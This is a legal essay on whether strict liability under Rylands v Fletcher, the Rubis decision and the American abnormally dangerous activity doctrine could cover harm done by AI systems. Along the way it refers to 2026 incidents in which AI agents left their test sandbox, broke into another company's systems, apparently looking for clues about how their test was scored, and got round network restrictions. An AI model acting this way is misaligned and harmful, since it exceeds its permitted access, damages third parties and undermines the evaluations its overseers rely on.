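American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what is forbidden, or that let officials enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court invalidated a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The justices objected that judges had to guess how much risk a typical version of each crime posed and how much risk was enough to count.

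The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of a precursor has a similar weakness. As quoted in Reason, it covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Almost any advance in AI could do so, and experts disagree about which ones would. The six listed traits make the definition more concrete, though "greatly accelerate" still leaves prosecutors much discretion. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. To prove recklessness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. This gives defendants some protection, but it is hard to say what risk a researcher has ignored when the forbidden trait is unclear.

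Indian courts apply a similar rule. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law against "grossly offensive" online messages, partly because it was vague. But that was a free-speech case, and courts give economic laws more latitude.

Congress could fix much of this by having the new department publish specific tests, such as whether a system can complete a defined set of research tasks without help, and by punishing only developers that ignored the results. The simplest rule would rely on the amount of computing alone, as the bill's pause does. A threshold of 10^25 operations would give developers clear notice, but it would also cover many systems that are not especially dangerous. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold.

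## Does the rule in Rylands v Fletcher cover an AI system that escapes?

The rule in Rylands v Fletcher, which English judges developed in the 1860s, lets people keep dangerous things on land but makes them pay for the damage if those things escape, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It applies only after an accident, whereas governments can ban or license a business before it hurts anyone.

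AI researchers already talk about models "escaping" from a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running untested software. The comparison with a burst reservoir works fairly well, because a developer that tests a model's hacking ability keeps something dangerous for its own purposes, and very few other people do anything similar. But the rule concerns tangible things that cause physical damage, and a model that breaks into a company's servers doesn't easily fit that description. Under current English law, the company's claim under the rule would probably fail.

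### The flooded coal mine

Lord Leggatt (2026) retold the facts of *Rylands v Fletcher* in *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* before applying the rule to a leaking petrol station. In 1860 John Rylands arranged for a reservoir to supply his mill. The site lay above old mine shafts blocked with soil. When the reservoir filled, water burst through one of the shafts, ran through abandoned workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's colliery. *The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher*, a textbook chapter, says the contractors were careless in failing to block the shafts properly. Rylands himself had not been negligent, so on ordinary principles Fletcher had no claim against him.

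Fletcher won anyway. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that a landowner who stores something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is normally liable for the damage when it gets out. He reasoned that the neighbour would have been safe if the owner had not brought it there. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in 1868. Lord Cairns added that the rule covered only a "non-natural" use of land, and judges have argued about that phrase ever since.

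Recent disasters may have influenced the judges. The UK Human Rights Blog, which barristers run, notes that the Dale Dyke dam collapse killed 238 people in 1864. Rylands's reservoir was modest and hurt nobody. A court might likewise be more willing to extend the law just after an AI system had killed people than after the accidents of 2026.

Today a claimant has to prove five things:

- The defendant kept something that creates an exceptionally high risk of harm if it gets out, and knew this or should have known it.
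- The defendant brought the thing onto land and kept it there. Rainwater that collects by itself doesn't count.
- Keeping it there was a non-natural use of the land, meaning one that is out of the ordinary or specially dangerous.
- The thing escaped from the land.
- The escape caused a type of damage that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

The defendant can still avoid liability by showing that the claimant, a third party or an act of God caused the harm. An act of God is a natural event so extreme that nobody could be expected to guard against it.

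### How later judges narrowed the rule

In 1942 a shell exploded at a munitions factory run by J. Lyons & Co. and injured Norah Read, a government inspector working there. She did not allege negligence, and in *Read v Lyons* (1947) the House of Lords rejected her claim because the explosion had injured her inside the factory, so nothing had escaped. For the same reason, the rule would not help an employee whom a model harmed on the developer's own premises. It also would not cover the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal software service, since the damage never left the company.

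*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) added the requirement of foreseeable damage. Workers at a tannery regularly spilled small amounts of solvent, which seeped into the ground and travelled about 1.3 miles to a borehole that supplied public drinking water. The House of Lords ruled for the tannery because nobody there could reasonably have foreseen this type of damage. Lord Goff also refused to develop *Rylands* into a general rule of strict liability for "ultra-hazardous" operations, as Exchange Chambers' *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant* explains. He thought Parliament was better placed to take that step, which American courts had already taken under the heading of abnormally dangerous activities.

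In the same year, the High Court of Australia abandoned Rylands as a separate rule and absorbed it into the law of negligence. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding had started a fire at a cold store in Tasmania, which ruined a large stock of frozen vegetables. The court held that a person who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto land must make sure that reasonable care is taken, and cannot avoid that duty by hiring a contractor. The greater the danger, the more care the law requires. If the Australian government sued OpenAI in Australia over the Medicare breach, it would have to prove a lack of care, although the standard would be demanding and OpenAI could not blame an outside firm.

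In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords came close to abandoning the rule but kept it. A pipe carrying water to a block of council flats had leaked unnoticed for a long time. The water washed away an embankment that supported a gas main, and the gas company sued for the cost of repairs. The Lords held that a three-inch water pipe does not create an exceptional risk. Lord Bingham described the rule as a "sub-species of nuisance", the branch of law that protects people's use of their land. He and Lord Hoffmann concluded that it could not cover death or personal injury, though the case didn't require them to decide the point. Lord Bingham also said the use of land must be "extraordinary and unusual", which would exempt many dangerous businesses because they are common.

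The Court of Appeal relied partly on that statement in *Gore v Stannard* (2012), where about 3,000 tyres caught fire at a tyre-fitting business and the fire spread to the neighbouring premises. The judges rejected the neighbour's claim because storing tyres was ordinary for a tyre business on an industrial estate, and nobody would have regarded it as exceptionally risky. They also reasoned that only the fire had escaped, not the tyres.

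### The leaking petrol station

*Rubis* came from the Bahamas to the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. In November 2012, a pipe feeding one of the pumps began to leak at a Nassau petrol station that the fuel company Rubis had just bought and leased to a firm called Fiorente. About 24,000 gallons of petrol escaped before the pipe was repaired in January 2013. Lillian Russell owned a house across the road. An earlier leak in 1994, when the station had a different owner, had made her well water undrinkable and spoiled the fruit on her trees.

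Russell sued Rubis in 2015 over both leaks, and the trial judge awarded her $692,825. The Bahamian Court of Appeal ruled that Rubis was not responsible for the 1994 leak but upheld its liability for the later one, and cut the award to $159,450. No court had found Rubis careless, so its liability depended on Rylands. The company argued that the rule did not apply.

Rubis first argued that Fiorente should be liable for the petrol because Fiorente had bought it and occupied the station. Lord Leggatt replied that the rule applies to whoever creates the risk by bringing a dangerous thing onto land and keeping it there, whether or not they own or occupy the land. The lease required Fiorente to run a petrol station, open at all hours, and to sell only petrol supplied by Rubis. Rubis also provided the tanks and pumps, and only Rubis or a contractor it approved could carry out repairs beyond routine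 maintenance. These two facts together made Rubis responsible, though a landowner who had merely given permission would not have been. Fiorente might have been liable too, but Russell had not sued it.

Rubis also argued that petrol stations are an ordinary use of land. It relied on American courts, many of which refuse to treat underground petrol tanks as abnormally dangerous because careful owners can make them safe, because they serve the community, and because they are everywhere. Lord Leggatt rejected all three reasons:

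- Whether care could have prevented the escape is irrelevant in English law. A thing is dangerous for this purpose if it is exceptionally likely to do serious harm once it is out, however unlikely the escape was.
- The benefit to the community is a matter for planning authorities. It does not explain why one unlucky neighbour should bear the cost.
- A business can be commonplace and still be specialised. If nearly everyone does something, such as running water pipes through a house, people can fairly be expected to put up with each other's accidents. Very few people store petrol in bulk, so their neighbours get no such trade-off.

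The last of these makes the biggest change to the law. The Privy Council's *Press Summary of Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* (2026) states that the new test is whether the activity is "carried on by a large proportion of persons". If it is not, and an escape would be exceptionally dangerous, the rule applies. A petrol station is therefore a non-natural use of land even on a street where petrol stations are normal.

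Lord Leggatt also doubted that the rule excludes personal injury. He gave the example of Aberfan, the Welsh village where a tip of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, mostly children. On the view Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann took in *Transco*, those responsible for the tip would have to pay for the school building without proof of fault, but the children's families would have to prove negligence. Lord Leggatt objected that such a law "places more value on real property than on human life". The judges left the question open because Russell was claiming only for her property.

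Russell won these arguments but lost her award, because no court had properly decided whether petrol from the 2012 leak ever reached her land. The trial judge thought he had to assume that it did, since Rubis's lawyers had not challenged her expert on the point. But the expert had never said which leak the traces in her groundwater came from. An independent engineering report mapped the 2012 contamination and showed that it stopped short of her property, and the largest trace that Rubis's consultants found above the reportable limit was less than one part in 200 million. The Privy Council sent the case back for a decision on the evidence. It also advised both sides to settle, since their legal costs must already have exceeded any damages she could realistically win.

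Strict liability thus spared Russell from proving carelessness, but she still had to prove that the escaped petrol had damaged her property. Victims of AI accidents may have the same difficulty proving what caused the damage. A company that finds an intruder in its network might not be able to tell whether it was an escaped model, a customer's agent or a human thief using the same software.

It is not yet clear how much *Rubis* changes English law. Privy Council decisions do not bind English courts, so a trial judge would still have to follow *Gore v Stannard* where the two conflict. But the judges who decided *Rubis* also sit on the UK Supreme Court, which could adopt its reasoning. Richard Buckley argues in the New Law Journal that the decision could weaken the rule's link to nuisance and revive strict liability where negligence is very hard to prove.

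### Where an escaped model fits the rule

Hugging Face is an American company, and American law would probably govern a real dispute with OpenAI. But suppose both companies were English and Hugging Face sued under Rylands over the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

Whether a model is dangerous enough would depend on the system and its settings. A model that can only suggest recipes would not qualify, but OpenAI's agents in July probably would, because the company had switched off their cyber filters to learn how well they could hack. Under *Rubis*, judges ask how likely an escape is to cause damage and how severe the damage would probably be. The July break-in showed that the likelihood was high. OpenAI could argue about severity, because the agents mostly copied data and did little lasting harm. That argument will weaken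 as models become more capable.

Whether better containment could have prevented an accident is one of the hardest questions about AI safety, but English law would make it irrelevant, because the Privy Council held in *Rubis* that strict liability does not depend on the answer. Many American courts would count against strict liability the fact that better containment could have prevented an accident, as it might have in several of the accidents of 2026.

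Frontier AI development is also clearly specialised. A handful of companies train the most powerful models, and few organisations test them with the safeguards off. People who use AI do not take part in this work, just as motorists do not take part in storing petrol. Developers could not rely on AI's wide benefits either, since *Rubis* rules out weighing them. But if businesses of every kind come to run agents on their own systems, that would become an everyday activity, and negligence would be the better rule for it under Lord Leggatt's test.

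*Rubis* also helps to identify who is responsible when several companies are involved. Developers often run their models on servers in somebody else's data centre. The owner of the building would normally be in the position of Lord Wilton, who owned the land where Rylands built his reservoir. Lord Leggatt thought Fletcher could not have sued Lord Wilton. Giving permission is not enough to make an owner liable under the rule. An outside firm that built a test on a developer's instructions would probably not be liable under it either, because the person who gives the directions is responsible.

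The British government's test of Claude Mythos 5 is a less straightforward case. The AI Security Institute ran the test and chose its settings, so it looks more like the model's keeper than Anthropic does. Anthropic's position would depend on how much control it had over the test. Rubis's contract to supply petrol gave it charge of the tanks, and a developer that merely supplied a model would have much less control.

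The rule fits open-weight release badly. Once a developer has published the weights, it no longer keeps the model in any useful sense, and other people decide where to run it. The release is also deliberate. In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), where police had fired a gas canister into a shop to drive out a gunman, the judge doubted that the rule covered the intentional release of a dangerous thing. The victim of a criminal who downloaded an open model would need a different legal claim.

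The victim should have little difficulty proving foreseeability in a case like July's. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the type of harm must be foreseeable but the way it comes about need not be. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so a break-in was an obvious possibility, even if nobody guessed that the agents would attack Hugging Face for clues about how their test was scored. Foreseeability is less clear for the Medicare breach because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to attack anything. But agents in training had got around network restrictions a few weeks earlier, which should have made this type of accident foreseeable.

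The defence that a third party caused the harm would often work for a developer if someone stole a model's weights and used them in an attack. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the Privy Council refused to hold a tenant liable for a flood caused by a stranger who had deliberately blocked the tenant's basin and left the tap running. But a defendant who should have guarded against the outsider can still be liable. In *Northwestern Utilities* (1936), a Canadian gas company had to pay for a hotel fire because it knew that the city was digging near its mains and had not checked them for damage. A developer that stored valuable weights carelessly could likewise be liable, although the victim would then in effect be proving negligence.

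The developer could not treat the agent as the third party, since an AI has no legal personality. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers whose work the Ministry of Justice backs, compares an autonomous AI with a child. When an adult's wrongdoing leads a child to cause harm, the child's own choice usually does not relieve the adult of responsibility. Blackburn's precedents in 1866 point the same way, since many of them concerned straying cattle, which also choose where they go.

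### Is a model a "tangible thing"?

Lord Leggatt wrote that the rule protects people from "physical damage caused by a tangible thing which escapes from land". He was explaining how Rylands differs from nuisance, and software was not at issue, so a later judge could read the words as describing past cases rather than limiting the rule. Still, they describe those cases accurately, and each part of the phrase makes it harder for the victim of an escaped AI model to rely on the rule.

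The land requirement is probably the smallest of these difficulties. A model's weights are stored on physical drives in a building, just as petrol is stored in a tank. Judges have also been flexible about what counts as land. The rule has covered gas in pipes under city streets, and the judge in *Rigby* saw no difference in principle between a tiger that escapes from its owner's land and one that escapes from a wagon on the highway. On that reasoning, a court could presumably apply the rule to an AI system that escapes from a rented server.

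It is harder to say what escaped. An agent can attack another company by sending commands over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and that seems to be what happened in July. The developer could then argue, as in the tyre case, that the dangerous thing never left. Lord Leggatt remarked that some people might find this distinction too subtle, and a judge who agreed might treat the model and its commands as one danger. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, the event would look more like an escape. Even then, the comparison with an escaped tiger is imperfect, because the original model would still be on the developer's servers.

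Judges have applied the rule to one intangible thing, electric current. In 1893 an English court accepted that it could cover current that leaked from a tramway and disturbed a telephone company's lines. In 1902 the Privy Council took the same view of current from the Cape Town tramways that interfered with messages on an undersea telegraph cable. The telegraph company still lost, because the current had not injured the cable and had only disrupted unusually sensitive equipment. These cases may be the best precedents for AI. They suggest that the rule can cover a danger that is invisible and travels along a wire, but that disturbing someone's communications is not enough damage.

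Computer data has an awkward status in English law. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* that nobody can possess a database in the way they possess a physical object. But in the early 1990s a criminal court had convicted a hacker of damaging computer disks, reasoning that altering the files altered the magnetic particles on them. A victim whose files an agent had deleted could use this reasoning to argue that its drives were physically damaged. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had only copied the files.

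The harm to Hugging Face was mostly the copying and the expense of responding to it. English tort law treats expense that doesn't follow from injury or physical damage as pure economic loss, which it compensates only in limited circumstances. Rylands would be a poor way to recover that expense even if a court accepted that a model is a "thing".

Other accidents would fit better. An agent might open the gates of a dam or disable the cooling at a chemical plant. The flood or explosion would cause ordinary physical damage, and the victim's remaining difficulty would be that what escaped from the developer was a stream of instructions. If the accident killed people, their families would also need the courts to resolve the doubt about personal injury in their favour. Most of the harm that worries AI safety researchers involves deaths, so that part of *Rubis* could matter more for AI than the ruling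 on petrol stations.

#### Should a court extend the rule?

Lord Leggatt's reasons for strict liability apply well to AI. A developer imposes a risk on strangers who impose no similar risk in return. The developer is usually a large company, while many potential victims are people of modest means. Victims also know little about the developer's precautions, and after the July breach much of the evidence about those precautions came from OpenAI itself.

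But the rule has always concerned a limited group of neighbours. Lord Leggatt wrote of the risk to people "in the vicinity", and the solvent in *Cambridge Water* travelled 1.3 miles. On the internet, distance doesn't limit who is at risk. A reservoir owner can estimate the worst possible flood from the volume of water and the shape of the valley, and buy insurance accordingly. A developer whose model spread malicious code could owe money to millions of claimants. Judges tend to be wary of liability with no obvious limit, though some people would argue that the scale of the harm is exactly why the developer should pay.

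Lord Leggatt agreed with Lord Goff that it may be desirable to leave any further expansion of strict liability for high-risk operations to legislatures, although he saw no reason for courts to cut back existing protection. Parliament has often legislated in this way, imposing strict liability for escapes of stored gas, radioactive material, water from the mains and certain waste. A court that extended Rylands to AI would have to set aside this advice as well as the words "tangible" and "physical", which seems unlikely unless an accident is much worse than those of 2026.

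### What English lawyers expect instead

A barrister writing on the UK Human Rights Blog compared the July breach to Rylands. Like Fletcher's mine workings, the flaw in OpenAI's software was a hidden route that the defendant did not know about, and an agent that can conspire with other agents is plainly likely to do mischief if it escapes. The barrister accepts that there is a case for a new form of strict liability, since a victim may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an opaque system. But the barrister concludes that the courts are unlikely to create one, because most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence, and trespass to goods may cover the rest.

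That seems right as a prediction about judges, but it is a little optimistic about the victims' prospects. Trespass to goods means interfering directly with someone else's belongings. In early 2026 a court found Saudi Arabia liable for it after it infected a critic's phones with spyware. Saudi Arabia did so on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended the July break-in. According to the post, there are no cases yet on unintentional intrusions into a database. English courts have also refused to impose liability for accidental trespass to goods where the defendant was entirely without fault. In *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), contractors who cut a buried cable they had no reason to know about owed nothing. Trespass therefore does not replace strict liability, and negligence has its own difficulty with pure economic loss.

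The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to explain how English law applies to harm caused by AI. The final version, published in July 2026, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but courts will probably find it persuasive, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier statement on cryptocurrency.

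A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that people who develop, deploy or operate AI will generally not be liable to strangers, meaning people with whom they have no contract, unless they were negligent or acted deliberately. The taskforce recognises an exception under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the exception generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car.

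A person can also be liable without personal fault if they owe a non-delegable duty, meaning one they cannot pass on to somebody else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable for harm done by a diagnostic AI even if it had chosen the system carefully. This helps patients and employees, who already have a relationship with the defendant, but a stranger whose systems an escaped agent attacks has no such relationship.

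For everyone else, the taskforce relies on negligence and expects it to work tolerably well. Whittaker, who served on the statement's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers are unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous, but are likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The July breach falls into the second category, and OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that an attack by agents it had told to hack was unforeseeable.

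A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. The taskforce does not rule out liability for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but it expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. That doubt is reasonable, and similar concerns led judges to treat reservoirs and explosives differently from ordinary belongings.

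The taskforce suggests ways that existing law could help victims who cannot see inside the system. As Mandagere explains, if a developer should have kept records and did not, a court may judge the victim's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Experts may be able to reconstruct what happened by running experiments. If a harm had several causes, the victim may only need to show that the developer's carelessness materially contributed to it.

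They would not help a victim who can prove exactly what happened but cannot show that anyone was careless. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the type of failure hard to predict. Under Rylands, the unpredictability of an escape is no excuse if the type of damage was foreseeable. The difference will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce itself accepts that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the existing law.

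Parliament may narrow the gap for some victims. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 Act, including whether software on its own should count as a product. Even if software does count, the Act compensates people only for death, injury and damage to private property, so a business in Hugging Face's position would still have to prove negligence.

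## How do American courts decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous?

American courts, unlike English ones, impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities even if nothing escaped from the defendant's land. To decide which activities qualify, most judges use a test from one of the three Restatements.

### Three versions of the test

The American Law Institute first used the word "ultrahazardous". Under its 1938 definition, an activity was ultrahazardous if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was "not a matter of common usage". In *Midwest Oil Co. v. City of Aberdeen*, South Dakota's highest court applied the definition to a ten-inch water main and found that supplying a city with water was not ultrahazardous. Shavell, who wants courts to drop the common-usage condition, thinks the 1938 drafters invented it.

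Some courts still use the old definition. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), holding a pest controller strictly liable after his cyanide gas leaked into a neighbouring shop, and a federal court in California quoted it as current law in March 2025.

The Second Restatement, published in 1977, changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the definition with six factors. In a 1990 opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, Judge Richard Posner illustrated them with an 1822 New York case. A man in a hot-air balloon came down by accident in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that ran to rescue him trampled the crops. He had to pay the gardener even though he had not been careless.

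| Factor in the Second Restatement | How it applied to the balloonist |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Balloons were likely to come down in the wrong place |
| The likelihood that the harm will be great | He could have crashed into the crowd |
| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Nobody could yet steer a balloon to an exact landing |
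| The extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Few people flew balloons |
| Inappropriateness of the activity to the place | New York was crowded, and there was open country nearby |
| The extent to which the danger outweighs the value to the community | Flying for fun was not valuable enough to offset the risk |

The drafters gave no formula for combining the factors. According to their commentary, strict liability ordinarily requires several of the factors but not all of them, and the essential question is whether the risk is unusual enough to justify it. Judges who agree on all the facts can therefore still reach different results.

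The Third Restatement (2010) went back to two conditions. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. This differs from the earlier versions in several ways:

- The remaining risk must be highly significant. Under the Second Restatement, a victim could argue that care did not entirely eliminate the risk, which is true of almost everything.
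- The court must assume that everyone is careful, including the victim and any outsiders, and not just the defendant.
- The location and the value of the activity are no longer separate factors. The drafters explicitly disavowed the value factor, according to Simmons (2009) in the Wake Forest Law Review, so a developer or a chemical company could not escape strict liability by pointing to its benefits to society.
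- Common usage rules out strict liability altogether, as Ramakrishnan points out, whereas in the Second Restatement it only counts against it.

Some states still use older versions of the test. Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's rule as late as 2009, in a blasting case reprinted in Open Casebook. Oregon courts consider the six factors but don't treat them as binding. Illinois's model jury instructions still use the word "ultrahazardous." The same activity could therefore be abnormally dangerous in one state but not in another.

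### Who decides, and for which harms

In most states the judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and the jury decides what caused the harm and how much money the victim should get. In a negligence case, by contrast, the jury usually decides whether the defendant was careful enough.

Posner explained why a judge is suited to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A jury is good at finding out what happened in one accident, such as whether a valve was loose, but whether it is dangerous to move a chemical by rail is a question about a whole industry, and the evidence is mostly in published reports. He accepted that a judge could hold a hearing if the facts were in real dispute, but he could not find a reported case in which one had. A few courts treat the question as one of fact, and he cited Arkansas as an example.

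Appeals court judges can decide for themselves whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, without deferring to the trial judge. Once a state's highest court has classified an activity as abnormally dangerous, everyone who carries it on in that state is strictly liable.

Under the Second Restatement, a victim can recover without proving fault only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting for a logging road frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court would have held the blaster liable without proof of fault for flying rocks or cracked walls. It refused to do so for the mink because frightening animals is not the risk that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. The farmer would have had to prove negligence.

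The Third Restatement also limits strict liability to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. A victim who has lost only money usually has to bring a different claim.

### The leaking tank car

The best-known modern case on the test is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which Posner wrote the opinion. It is standard reading in American torts courses, according to Sykes (2007).

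On 2 January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, which is used to make acrylic fibres and plastics, is toxic and can catch fire at 30°F. A week later the car reached a railway yard just south of Chicago, where workers noticed liquid gushing from the bottom outlet, whose lid had broken. About a quarter of the load escaped before they stopped the leak. The spill forced about 3,000 people to leave their homes temporarily, according to the trial judge, Moran, in *Memorandum and Order*. The state made Indiana Harbor Belt, the small railway that ran the yard, clean up the site at a cost of $981,022.75.

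The railway sued Cyanamid for negligence and strict liability. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, but Posner and two colleagues reversed that decision after considering the Second Restatement's factors.

**Could care have eliminated the risk?** Posner thought this was the best question to start with, because negligence is the normal rule and there is no need to replace it when it works. Acrylonitrile does not eat through the valves of a well-kept tank car, so he concluded that someone had been careless, whether the car's owner, the shipper (Cyanamid), the railway that hauled the car north or the yard's own staff. On the evidence he had, the danger of a spill from a carefully maintained car was "negligible". The trial judge had found that there is always some risk in transporting large quantities of anything. Posner called this a truism and said the question was how likely a spill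 was if people took care.

**How great were the risk and the possible harm?** The chemical was plainly hazardous, but it was only the 53rd most hazardous of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes. The railway's lawyer conceded that her argument would make shippers strictly liable for all 52 more hazardous materials, and quite possibly for the 72 less hazardous ones.

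**Was it the wrong place?** The spill happened in a crowded metropolitan area, which seems to favour the railway, but hazardous shipments are hard to keep out of cities because railway lines meet there. Chicago's yards handled the third-largest volume of such shipments in the country. Sending the chemicals around every city would have been extremely expensive, and could have led to more accidents by requiring longer journeys on worse track. Posner suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place instead, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport.

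Posner said little about whether the activity was uncommon or worth the danger. He noted that nobody had proposed a safer chemical that Cyanamid could make instead.

He also thought the railway had sued the wrong kind of defendant. Courts classify activities rather than substances, and the activity here was moving acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area. Cyanamid was mainly the manufacturer and shipper. The railway's lawyer had not argued that Cyanamid was also a transporter because it had leased and filled the car. The railway could still pursue its negligence claim.

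The ruling is narrower than is often thought, because Posner relied heavily on what the railway had failed to show. A claimant with good evidence that carefully maintained equipment still fails regularly would have a much stronger case. Critics complain that later judges have often assumed, without looking for evidence, that care would be enough, and that this has left little of the doctrine. The complaint seems fair about those judges, but less so about Posner, who did ask for evidence.

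### Petrol and fireworks

Other courts have been more willing to find that danger remains. Posner had to distinguish the Supreme Court of Washington's *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), which also concerned a dangerous liquid spilled in transit.

In 1967, a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke loose from a lorry near Olympia and fell onto the road below. Carol House, who was 17, drove into the spilled petrol and died in the fire. The haulage company showed that it had serviced the trailer regularly and that even a very careful inspection would not have revealed the weakness, and the jury found in its favour.

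The state's highest court overturned the verdict, held the company strictly liable and sent the case back for a jury to decide only the damages. Its main reason was that care cannot make it safe to haul thousands of gallons of petrol at speed among other traffic, because the haulier cannot detect every hidden defect or control other drivers. Its other main reason was that a fire will usually destroy the evidence a victim would need to prove negligence. The court contrasted the case with one about a burst water main in Seattle, in which it had refused to impose strict liability a year earlier. Justice Rosellini added that a haulier can spread the cost of accidents among its customers.

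Posner accepted that the roads are dangerous enough to make hauling petrol abnormally dangerous, and pointed out that the defendant in the Washington case was the haulier itself. He was less persuaded by the argument about evidence, because the evidence in the Chicago case had survived and he thought courts should wait for a case in which it had been lost.

The Washington ruling might be harder to reach under the Third Restatement's 2010 test. The judges counted other people's negligence as part of the danger, but a court applying that test would have to assume that the other drivers were careful. The victim would have to show that the risk from hidden defects and unavoidable accidents was high enough by itself.

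The Supreme Court of Washington went further in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991). At a Fourth of July display in 1987, a firework shot out sideways, flew 500 feet and exploded near the crowd. It set Danny Klein's clothes on fire, burned his face and seriously injured his eyes. His lawyers blamed the way Pyrodyne's staff had set up the display, and Pyrodyne blamed a defective shell, but the explosion had destroyed the evidence.

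The court found that fireworks displays met four of the six factors, which was enough to make them abnormally dangerous. They carried a high risk of serious injury that no amount of care could eliminate, and few people put them on. The last two factors were missing because the fairground was a suitable place and Americans evidently thought the tradition was worth the danger.

Pyrodyne argued that fireworks on the Fourth of July are about as common as an activity can be. The majority replied that many people watch displays but very few set them off. Three of the nine judges thought watching was the more important activity and would have found that displays were in common usage. The majority's approach seems better, because spectators do not create the danger. The disagreement shows how much can depend on how the activity is described. Transporting petrol, for example, is common if it includes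 driving an ordinary car with a full tank, but not if it means only driving a tanker.

The three judges also thought that the state's licensing and safety rules reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Justice Dolliver wrote that "nothing in human life is risk free" and that no other state's courts had made firework companies strictly liable. The majority had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rules, reasoning that legislators would hardly have required a licence, an exam and $1 million of insurance for something safe. All nine judges agreed that the insurance statute made Pyrodyne liable in any case.

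Pyrodyne's last argument was that the shell's manufacturer had been negligent. Under the Second Restatement, this would have been no defence. The court took a middle position, under which an outsider's negligence excuses the defendant only if it was unforeseeable in relation to the activity's special danger. The argument failed because a faulty shell is obviously foreseeable to a firework company.

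### Why those who sell dangerous things are not strictly liable

In July 1982 a prisoner breaking out of a jail in Portland, Oregon, shot Irving Burkett in the head. The gun was a .22 calibre pistol small enough to pass as the decoration on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the companies he believed had made it. A federal court rejected his claims of negligence and a defective product, so he argued that designing, making and selling such guns to the public was abnormally dangerous.

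The federal court asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether state law allowed this, and in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985) the judges said it did not. Nobody had claimed that the factory or the shop was dangerous. The danger appeared only when someone used the gun. The judges held that an activity must be dangerous in itself to carry strict liability, because otherwise a company would have to pay for every serious injury caused by a product that had no defect. They found that every common-law court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion, apart from one trial court whose decision had been reversed.

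The Third Restatement's commentary, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, treats blasting as the typical abnormally dangerous activity, partly because it causes harm "essentially on its own". The neighbour merely owns a house nearby, and nobody else needs to do anything for the harm to occur. A gun in a shop is different because someone has to buy it and fire it. According to the commentary on gun sales that Ramakrishnan quotes, the danger of guns lies in "their improper use". He reports that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to sellers of highly dangerous items.

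Courts have applied the rule to products other than guns. Posner ruled for Cyanamid partly on the ground that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after it leaves the premises, even if the danger is foreseeable. The Illinois Courts also list the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as not abnormally dangerous.

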